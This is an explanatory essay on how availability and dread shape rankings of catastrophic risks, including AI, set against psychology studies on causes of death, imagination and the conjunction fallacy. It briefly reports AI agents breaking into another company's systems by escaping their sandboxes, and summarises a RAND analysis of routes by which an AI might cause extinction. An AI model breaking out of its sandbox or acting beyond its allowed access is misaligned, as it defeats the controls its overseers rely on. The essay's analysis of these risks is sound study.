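# How availability and dread shape the ranking of catastrophic risks, including AI

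## What are availability and dread, and why do they matter for ranking catastrophes?

Much of the psychology of risk perception, the study of how people judge dangers, concerns the influence of availability and dread. Availability is the ease with which examples of a danger come to mind. Dread is a set of judgments about how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening a hazard is. Both affect how people and governments rank hazards by likelihood, harm or urgency. Artificial intelligence is hard to place in such a ranking because an AI catastrophe is a forecast, while nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed millions of people.

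### The concreteness objection and two replies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organization, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed the methods that current AI systems use.

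In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023), a philosopher of technology at UMass Boston, argued that AI did not belong alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and compared their records. COVID-19 killed almost 7 million people. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000, cancers killed many more in the following years, and the Cuban missile crisis nearly caused a nuclear war in 1962. For AI there are stories instead, such as the "paper clip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that wrecks everything around it because its only instruction was to make paper clips. Eisikovits called such scenarios science fiction and wrote that AI was nowhere near able to do comparable damage.

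According to the concreteness objection, AI should rank below nuclear and biological threats because those have been demonstrated and AI catastrophe has not. A hazard is concrete to the extent that it can be described by definite events, places and victims. These events may be real or imagined, but the objection relies mainly on real ones. When a hazard has already struck, we know that it can happen, and investigators can count the dead, trace the causes and check whether a precaution helped. For a hazard that has never struck, we have to rely on argument for all of this.

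Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as saying that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He had not softened his view when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. LeCun blamed badly built "sandboxes" (the sealed computing environments meant to hold the agents) and called such incidents "totally preventable".

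That break-in weakens Eisikovits's 2023 premise that AI applications only execute specific tasks and are far from planning their own intermediate goals. This is hard to say of agents that hack a company on their own. But the break-in was not a catastrophe, and the central premise that no AI disaster has had a death toll comparable to Hiroshima's still holds.

The psychological reply to people who rank AI low is that they are judging its probability by how easily they can picture it. This reply rests on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability* as judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. They thought this was generally sensible because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But it leads to errors in a predictable direction because other things also affect recall. For example, a shocking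 event is memorable however rare it is.

When an event seems unique, people have no past instances to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to construct a story leading from the present to the event, and use the difficulty of doing so as a clue to its likelihood. If they can't find a reasonable story, they dismiss the event as impossible or nearly so. On this account, someone who can easily picture a mushroom cloud but not how software would kill anyone will rate software as the less likely danger before looking at any evidence about it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) note more generally in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that people attend to risks with salient historical examples, so they neglect new kinds of risk and very large catastrophes, which are too rare to supply many examples.

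Other critics use the same psychology to make the opposite charge, that AI catastrophe is easy to picture because films have depicted it for decades. Responding to the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues begin *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* by calling extinction by superintelligent AI a "well-known Hollywood plotline". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is ruder in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and praises the best-known book on AI extinction, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, partly as entertaining science fiction.

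A film adds vividness, which is how concrete, emotionally striking and rich in imagery a piece of information is. Vividness is a property of the information, not the hazard, so people can learn about the same hazard from a column of death rates or from footage of a burning street. Information can also be vivid without describing a real event. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that an accidental nuclear war feels more likely for a while after people watch a movie about one.

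Both sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is easy to picture. That may well depend on the catastrophe. People can easily picture a robot army, but not a gradual transfer of decisions to systems that nobody can correct.

Marcus also says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to annihilate humanity to doing it. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but his complaint closely resembles the cue in the availability account, where an event seems unlikely because people lack a good story of how it would happen. A listener can't tell from this kind of complaint alone whether the speaker has examined the possible routes and found that none would work, or has simply failed to think of one.

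In risk research, dread is a cluster of judgments that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening. Researchers measure it by having people rate hazards on scales, and a person can give nuclear war the highest score on every scale without feeling afraid at the time. Availability mostly affects how likely a hazard seems, while dread has more to do with how bad it seems and how much people want done about it. A hazard can be easy to recall without being dreaded. For example, most adults can easily recall a car crash, but few dread getting into a car.

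### Likelihood, harm and priority

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of ranking as the same. LeCun's remark about a nuclear holocaust ranks hazards by likelihood. Eisikovits mostly compares the harm each has done or could do. The 2023 statement was about priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) judge the statement by that word, arguing that a global priority ought to be among the most important and urgent problems humanity has. Someone could agree with LeCun that nuclear war is much more likely and still sign the statement without contradiction.

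Invented numbers for three hazards show how much the rankings can differ. Suppose that spending a billion dollars on preventing a hazard would cut its probability by a certain fraction. Multiplying the hazard's probability, the deaths it would cause and that fraction gives the average number of lives the money would save.

| Hazard | Chance in 50 years | Deaths if it happens | Fraction of the chance that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved |
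| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% (1st) | 10 million (3rd) | 1% | 50,000 (2nd) |
| B | 5% (2nd) | 500 million (2nd) | 1% | 250,000 (1st) |
| C | 1% (3rd) | 4 billion (1st) | 0.1% | 40,000 (3rd) |

A ranks first by likelihood, C by harm and B by priority. C has the most expected deaths (1% of 4 billion, or 40 million), but it ranks last by priority because the money would reduce them so little. If the reduction were 1% instead of 0.1%, C would rank first. The calculation leaves out many factors, including how fast returns fall as spending grows and whether the work can wait.

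Richards and colleagues point out that a large asteroid strike is a known danger to the species and has happened before, yet governments spend little on preventing one. They think this is reasonable, because the probability is low and the money would have to come from more pressing problems such as climate change. If they are right, a hazard should not rank high just because it has happened before, and the concreteness objection cannot rest on the historical record alone. Presumably it also requires a claim about probability, which LeCun offers.

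The same essay criticizes some arguments on the other side for treating extinction as infinitely bad. If importance is probability times harm, any extinction risk above zero is then infinitely important. A one-in-a-trillion extinction risk would outrank every finite disaster, however likely, and would tie with an extinction risk of one in two. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. They are right that such a rule cannot usefully rank risks. It is less clear how many of their opponents use it, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can argue that the risk is important without assuming infinite harm.

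Their stronger argument is about timing. An AI that meant to do without people would first need mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that run without them. They argue that people would see each step toward such an economy and have a chance to intervene. If so, most preventive work can wait, even if the eventual harm is enormous. It can't wait if the dangerous period could arrive before those steps, or if prevention takes decades to prepare. Two people who agree on the likelihood and the harm might still disagree on priority solely because they disagree about timing.

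### Catastrophe and extinction

Harm needs to be divided into global catastrophe and extinction. A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Extinction risk is the chance that a hazard kills everyone.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to show why the difference matters. Schubert and colleagues use a lightly adapted version with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. The question is whether the gap between the first and second outcomes is larger than the gap between the second and third. In a world of 8 billion, the second outcome kills 6.4 billion people, and the third adds another 1.6 billion deaths. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from 80% to extinction was the larger loss, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent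 any future generations from existing. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, has put humanity's potential future at 10^16 lives or more, over a million times the number of people now alive.

Someone who accepts that reasoning will rank hazards differently. If we count only expected deaths among the living, a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 80% of people is eight times worse than a 1% chance of one that kills everyone (640 million deaths against 80 million). If we also count Bostrom's future lives and assume that survivors of the partial disaster recover, the extinction hazard is worse by a factor of more than 100,000. The two rankings come from different answers to the moral question of whether lives that never begin count as losses, not from anyone being misled by a vivid image.

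Most of the events on record fall into neither category. Eisikovits cites almost 7 million deaths from COVID-19, which is less than a tenth of one percent of humanity, and the nuclear bombing of two cities was far smaller than a nuclear war between great powers would be. A nuclear war that kills billions is also a forecast, though it is based on weapons that exist and have been used.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes how his team asked whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could do so with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. He considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom, and the team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave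 survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. A designed combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone if something then hunted down the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. Vermeer concluded that it would be immensely hard for an AI to cause human extinction, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could happen.

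His scenarios also show that the usual categories of hazard can overlap. If an AI system released an engineered plague, that would be both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe, so people asked to rank "pandemics" against "AI" in a survey have to separate dangers that may occur together.

The word "doom" is ambiguous in the same way. Axios notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. So Elon Musk's estimate of around 20% and the 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, may not refer to the same event. Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, says that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

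### Where the research began

The study of these judgments grew out of work by the engineer Chauncey Starr, who asked in 1969 how much risk a society will accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He tried to infer the answer from accident statistics and economic data, assuming that the risks people live with are roughly the risks they find acceptable.

Tversky and Kahneman approached the subject through the psychology of judgment. In 1973 they were affiliated with the Hebrew University and the Oregon Research Institute. The institute also issued *Judgement Under Uncertainty*, which presents the heuristics as generally useful habits that sometimes cause severe errors. They thanked Paul Slovic, among others, for comments on the availability paper. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein formed the core of a group in Oregon that took up Starr's question but studied it by asking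 people directly. The group had people rate many hazards on many scales, then looked for the few dimensions behind the ratings. This approach is called the psychometric paradigm, and dread was one of the dimensions they found. By the time of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the work was meant to help regulators anticipate how the public would respond to a hazard and to improve communication between lay people, experts and officials.

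Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but that the heuristics people use bias their estimates in knowable ways. They thought that analyzing how someone reached a judgment might therefore show whether it was likely to be too high or too low.

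## How does ease of recall distort estimates of danger?

Few people know how many Americans die of asthma each year, but most will give an estimate if asked. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, they search their memory for cases (a cousin, a news story, a character in a film). If they recall many cases, or recall them quickly, they conclude that asthma kills a lot of people.

People don't have to finish searching their memory for examples, because they can tell early on how well the search will go. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers that participants named.

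Estimates of danger based on memory can go wrong in two ways. A person may have heard about some kinds of death far more than others, so the cases they remember are unrepresentative. Or the cases in memory may be representative, but some are easier to recall.

### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with a question that can be checked by counting words. They asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, so people who judge by availability should favor the first position. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter appears twice as often in first place as in third. Paying people for accuracy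 made no difference. All five letters are actually more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as words with K first.

The choice of letters allows another explanation. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman took their five from those eight. Someone who had correctly learned that most consonants appear more often at the start of a word would get all five wrong without searching memory for examples.

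Their study of famous names is harder to explain away, because they composed the lists themselves. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 names of very famous women (Elizabeth Taylor, for example) and 20 of less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Everyone had just heard a nearly balanced list, so the error must have come from memory rather than from hearing far more names of one sex.

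### Estimates of causes of death

The best-known study of how people judge real dangers is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers arranged 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, in 106 pairs. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization. The researchers chose the League members as some of the best-informed citizens in town.

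On an average pair of causes, 71% of the students and 77% of the League members picked the right one, compared with 50% by chance. They were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students thought so, and on average the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member's by a factor of 17.6. The two groups also made similar mistakes, which would not happen if people were guessing at random.

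People's answers about a pair of causes don't show which of the two they misjudge, so the researchers also asked other students to estimate the yearly number of deaths from each cause. For scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so the absolute figures aren't very reliable, but the pattern across causes was nearly the same in both groups. The table shows some of the results from the group given the motor vehicle figure. Its last column compares each estimate with the typical estimate for a cause of that actual frequency, based on a curve the researchers fitted to all the answers.

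| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate compared with the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 times as high |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times as high |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 times as high |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times as high |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times as high |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 times as high |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 times as high |
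| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 times as high |

Students in this group made two separate errors. One was to flatten the whole scale, overestimating causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimating more common ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but by the students' estimates it killed only 68 times as many. Availability could produce this flattening if people recall about the same number of cases for every cause, however common it is. Ignorance could also produce it, because people with only a vague idea of the numbers tend to guess somewhere in the middle. Botulism kills two people a year, so almost any wrong guess is too high.

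The other error concerns particular causes. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the estimate for tornadoes was five times as high. Flattening can't explain that gap, because it should affect two equally common causes equally. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were high relative to the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were low. They called the first group sensational and the second quiet killers. Lightning does not fit this distinction very well, because it isn't quiet, yet its estimate was much lower than the one for tornadoes.

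The students in the study put homicide at less than half its true number, although people who cite the study often say that the public overestimates it. The students overestimated homicide only relative to other causes of death that are about as common, most of which they underestimated even more. This is still a bias in how they ranked hazards.

Telling people about this bias did not help. The researchers warned 30 students that imaginable, memorable and heavily publicized causes of death tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them to correct for this. These students did no better than earlier participants who had not been warned. The researchers then showed students the earlier wrong answers and asked them to improve on them. Students who also got an explanation of the likely causes of error moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, against 52.4% for those who didn't.

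### What the newspapers printed

To find out where the errors came from, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through the Eugene *Register-Guard*, the local daily, for alternate months of 1975. In 184 days of papers, they found no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported 36 tornado deaths and one lightning death.

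Barbara Combs and Slovic published a fuller study of newspapers in 1979. According to a passage from it in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, there were about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The passage also puts deaths from disease at almost 1,000 times those from homicide. That figure looks too high, since the national rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92. Even at that ratio, the coverage nearly reversed the death statistics.

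News coverage of deaths is still out of proportion to how people die. Our World in Data, a research site, compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), homicide and drug overdoses got more attention than their share of deaths, and cancer and heart disease got less. FlowingData explains that news is about things out of the ordinary, and that few readers want to hear that the death rate is the same as yesterday. Every homicide story can be accurate, but a reader who takes the coverage as a sample of how people die will still overestimate how many deaths are homicides.

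It is harder to show that coverage causes the errors. In the 1978 study, the number of deaths the newspaper reported for a cause correlated with how far students overestimated that cause relative to the curve, at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other. No other single measure correlated more strongly. But editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting, in which case coverage and overestimation would be correlated even if coverage had no effect on readers.

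### Number of cases or ease of recall?

Tversky and Kahneman never settled whether people go by how many cases they recall or by how easily they recall them. Their experiment with famous names can't separate the two, because participants recalled more of the famous names and presumably found them easier to recall as well.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. Everyone then rated their own assertiveness. The people who recalled twelve examples rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. People asked for twelve examples of *un*assertive behavior even rated themselves as more assertive than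 people asked for twelve assertive ones. Both groups apparently took the difficulty of recalling twelve examples as evidence that there weren't many to find.

Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment in which participants heard music while recalling examples and had reason to blame it for their difficulty. The result reversed, and those with twelve examples rated themselves as more assertive than those with fewer. This is good evidence that the feeling of difficulty had caused the earlier result, since people based their ratings on the number of examples once the feeling seemed to mean nothing.

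Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) later conducted a meta-analysis of many such experiments and found a medium-sized effect on average. There were signs that publication bias had inflated the effect, and the feeling of ease accounted for only part of it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critical blog post, adds that people sometimes go by the number of examples rather than the ease of recalling them, even though the experimenter chose that number. A theory that allows for both outcomes needs to predict which one will occur, and according to the post, researchers may be less able to do this than they once seemed.

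The distinction probably matters less for estimates of danger than it does in the laboratory. Outside an experiment, nobody asks people to recall exactly twelve cases, and when people remember many cases of a hazard, those cases usually also come to mind easily. The source of the cases makes more difference to these estimates.

### Acquaintances or the news

Suppose someone asks a woman whether stroke or homicide kills more Americans. She has kept track of 300 relatives, friends and acquaintances for 20 years, or 6,000 person-years. If these people died at the national rates in the 1978 study, about 1,020 per million a year for stroke and 92 for homicide, she would know of an average of about six deaths from stroke and 0.5 from homicide.

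If someone remembers six deaths from stroke and one homicide, she will judge stroke to be six times as common a cause of death. The true ratio is 11, so she ranks the two correctly and gets the ratio roughly right. Scaled up to the 205 million Americans of the time, her six stroke deaths become 205,000 a year, very close to the actual 209,100, and her one homicide becomes 34,000, nearly double the true number. There is also a 58% chance that she would know of no homicide, and she would then estimate zero.

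Now suppose she relies on the Eugene newspaper, which in 184 days reported 278 deaths from homicide and 12 from stroke. If she remembers a quarter of each, she recalls about 70 homicides and three strokes, and concludes that homicide is 23 times as common as stroke. She remembered both equally well, so the whole error comes from the newspaper's selection of stories. If she also remembers homicides better, recalling a quarter of them but only a twelfth of the strokes, the ratio rises to 70.

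The students in the table put stroke only slightly ahead of homicide, an estimate that falls between the two answers. They may have drawn on both sources, or they may have known the right order but underestimated the difference.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tried to find out which source people use. They complained that Lichtenstein and colleagues had brought in availability to explain their results after the fact, and that neither they nor later researchers had derived specific predictions from it. So they defined four mechanisms precisely enough to test:

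- People count the deaths from each cause that they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how fluently they process the name of a hazard, which depends on how often they have met it. The researchers used the number of times that the word appears in print as a stand-in for this.
- People have a roughly accurate record of how often each hazard occurs, but the record is noisy, so their estimates drift toward the average.
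- People know only the typical death rate for a broad category, such as diseases or natural hazards, and apply it to everything in that category.

Participants in Germany compared pairs of hazards from three sets: the causes of death from the 1978 study, all types of cancer, and the infectious diseases that German doctors must report. Recall from one's own circle and the noisy but roughly accurate record predicted their choices best, and did so almost equally well. Exposure in print predicted them less well, which counts against the idea that people simply absorb the proportions of the news. The near tie leaves open whether people search for examples at all, because someone with a noisy record would make nearly the same choices as someone who counts deaths among acquaintances.

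People may judge a hazard differently when asked how bad it is rather than how often it occurs. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How do people judge risks*, compared availability with the affect heuristic, judging a hazard by the good or bad feeling it evokes. They asked students for three kinds of judgment: how many people a hazard kills, how much it is worth spending to save one person from dying of it, and how risky it seems. Recall of cases from their own circle explained the students' answers best overall, especially on frequency. Feelings such as dread mattered more in the other two judgments. Some students seemed to combine the two, for example by relying on feeling when recall did not give a clear answer. So a person could know that diabetes kills more people than murder and still want more money spent on preventing murder.

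*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) analyzed the data behind the 1978 conclusion alongside later replications. The bias in newspaper coverage held up, but people's tendency to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones appeared reliably only in the original data. This seriously weakens the popular claim that frightening headlines distort the public's sense of what kills people. The flattening of the scale, in which people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, is better supported, although it may have little to do with availability.

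News could still matter for hazards so rare that nobody knows a victim. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another group of students about their experience of each cause of death, and hardly any knew someone who had died in a tornado or from lightning. Knowing victims therefore can't explain why the estimate for tornadoes was five times as high as the one for lightning. The students said they had heard about tornado deaths in the media much more often. This is only one pair of hazards, but the same reasoning applies to anything that kills very few people in an ordinary year. In a circle of 300 people followed for 20 years, a hazard that kills 100 Americans a year would kill an average of 0.003 people.

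### Hazards outside the experiments

Every question in these studies had an answer that someone could look up, because the words, names or deaths had already occurred and been counted. Lichtenstein and colleagues left out causes of death that were obscure or that varied greatly from year to year. That was sensible in a test of accuracy, but it excludes hazards like pandemics and wars, which kill few people in most years but occasionally kill a great many.

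Smallpox was the only cause on the list with a current death rate of zero. Nobody in the United States had died of it since 1949, but the two groups of students gave estimates that averaged 88 and 37 deaths a year. They may have been thinking of old epidemics or been reluctant to write down a zero.

Past cases can also mislead people about how bad a hazard could get. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates of people who managed land on flood plains. These managers could remember plenty of floods, and the recent ones seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Kates blamed much of the difficulty in controlling floods on people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any that had happened before.

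## Does a danger that has never happened seem less likely when it is hard to picture?

Kates's flood-plain managers could draw on past floods, but nobody can remember a human extinction, so availability can affect how likely extinction seems only through imagination. Psychologists have studied whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, using elections, football seasons and an invented disease.

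### Imagining an election and an illness

Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, supposedly because people come to see causes for it. Carroll suspected that imagining the event was enough. Some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

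In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record. Perhaps a single event like an invitation is easier to picture than a number like a season's record.

Carroll's students could easily picture either man winning. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues studied what happens when people try to imagine something and fail. Students read about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about concrete symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read about abstract ones, such as a vague sense of disorientation and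 an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description before judging how likely they were to catch the disease, and others first imagined having it.

Imagining the concrete symptoms made the disease seem more likely than just reading about them did, while imagining the abstract symptoms made it seem less likely. The lower estimates must have come from trying to imagine the symptoms. An inflamed liver may sound rarer than a headache, but that can't explain the difference, because the students who only read the abstract description knew about the liver too.

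This experiment is the closest laboratory model of the claim that people neglect a risk because it is abstract. It applies best to someone who tries to picture a danger and can't, like Marcus looking for a good account of how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Most people have probably never tried to picture that, so they are more like the students who only read about the disease. Because the disease was invented, there was no true rate to compare with the students' estimates, so we can't tell whether any of them underestimated the risk.

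Real risks can also seem smaller when examples are hard to think of. Schwarz (2005) suggests that people who struggle to list eight things they do that increase their risk of heart disease may decide that they don't do much that is risky. Work on COVID-19 suggests that imagining a danger affects some people more than others. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a study in which imagining a personalized scenario increased the perceived risk of transmission specifically for older adults.

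### Why a longer story can seem more likely

A danger that people can't picture may become easier to picture once someone supplies the details. But every detail is one more thing that has to turn out true, so adding it can't make the story more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because whenever both happen, A happens. People who judge the combination to be more likely than A alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

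In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman showed that professionals make this mistake about world events. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, both in that year. An invasion of Poland was only one way relations could break down, yet the second group's estimates were more than three times as high.

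The table shows this result and two others from the same paper. All the figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers raise less than they would an ordinary average.

| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
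| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | California earthquake | 3.1% |

The flood estimates came from 245 students, who did no worse than the forecasters on this evidence.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. If Soviet troops did enter Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely, and this higher probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil result was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

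So mentioning a cause should make an event seem more likely mainly when the cause is plausible but hasn't yet occurred to the reader. In another of their studies, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it added that he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did.

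The forecasters' answers can't all be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group made the larger mistake. The story about Poland may have led one group to estimate too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because it didn't think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. Similarly, a scenario about a danger that has never happened may correct an oversight while also making people overconfident about the particular events it describes.

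They also warned that thinking in scenarios biases people toward outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps and against outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan has 14 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going well. Someone checking the plan step by step finds nothing to worry about, but the chance that the whole plan works is 0.95^14, or about 49%. Failure is slightly more likely than success, although each particular way of failing looks improbable. A catastrophe with many possible routes could be hard to take seriously for the same reason, because each route looks unlikely on its own.

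The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued, as an objection, that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make biases like this one disappear. Collins reviews his argument in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

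This is good evidence that people can follow the rule when they think of a set of cases. How to apply this approach to extinction is less clear. A pollster can ask in how many of 100 possible futures humanity dies out, but nobody can count those futures the way they could count men in a survey.

### Breaking a category into named causes

Adding detail can also raise a probability without any conjunction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is

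P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. If A is a category made up of two separate cases, A1 and A2, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Naming the specific cases an event includes, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them give more weight to ones they had in mind. Asking about each case separately raises the total further. In one of their studies, people gave death from natural causes a lower probability than the combined probability that others gave to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

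An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone's support for "humanity dies out this century" is 1 and their support for "humanity survives" is 19. They would estimate the chance of extinction at 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose they consider nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and all other causes separately, with support of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If their total support for extinction is the full sum of these, 2, their estimate almost doubles to 2/21, or about 9.5%, even though they have learned nothing new.

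Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004, however, that unpacking a category into untypical examples can *lower* its judged probability, apparently because people then think about weak examples instead of the strong ones they would have thought of anyway. Someone who illustrates the dangers of a technology with its strangest failure might therefore make those dangers as a whole seem less likely.

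YouGov got a result that resembles unpacking when it polled 1,000 US adult citizens in April 2023. Before mentioning any causes, it asked how concerned they were about the possibility of the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, pandemics 53%, climate change 52% and AI 46%. Overall, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the nine causes, nearly twice the share who were concerned when asked about human extinction in general.

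YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is not quite right because the conjunction rule applies to probabilities and the question was about concern. People might worry about nuclear weapons because they could kill millions even without ending humanity, or because something can be done about them. The gap of three percentage points for AI is also too small to mean much, since it is about the poll's margin of error.

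The answers about likelihood are better evidence. Seventy percent said that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% said that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. The nuclear question, as reported, had no time limit, though few people were probably thinking of a war more than a thousand years away. Another 19% were unsure about the next thousand years. People who did not know how to judge "the end of the human race" may well have found it easier to answer about a weapon they had heard of.

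### Psychological distance

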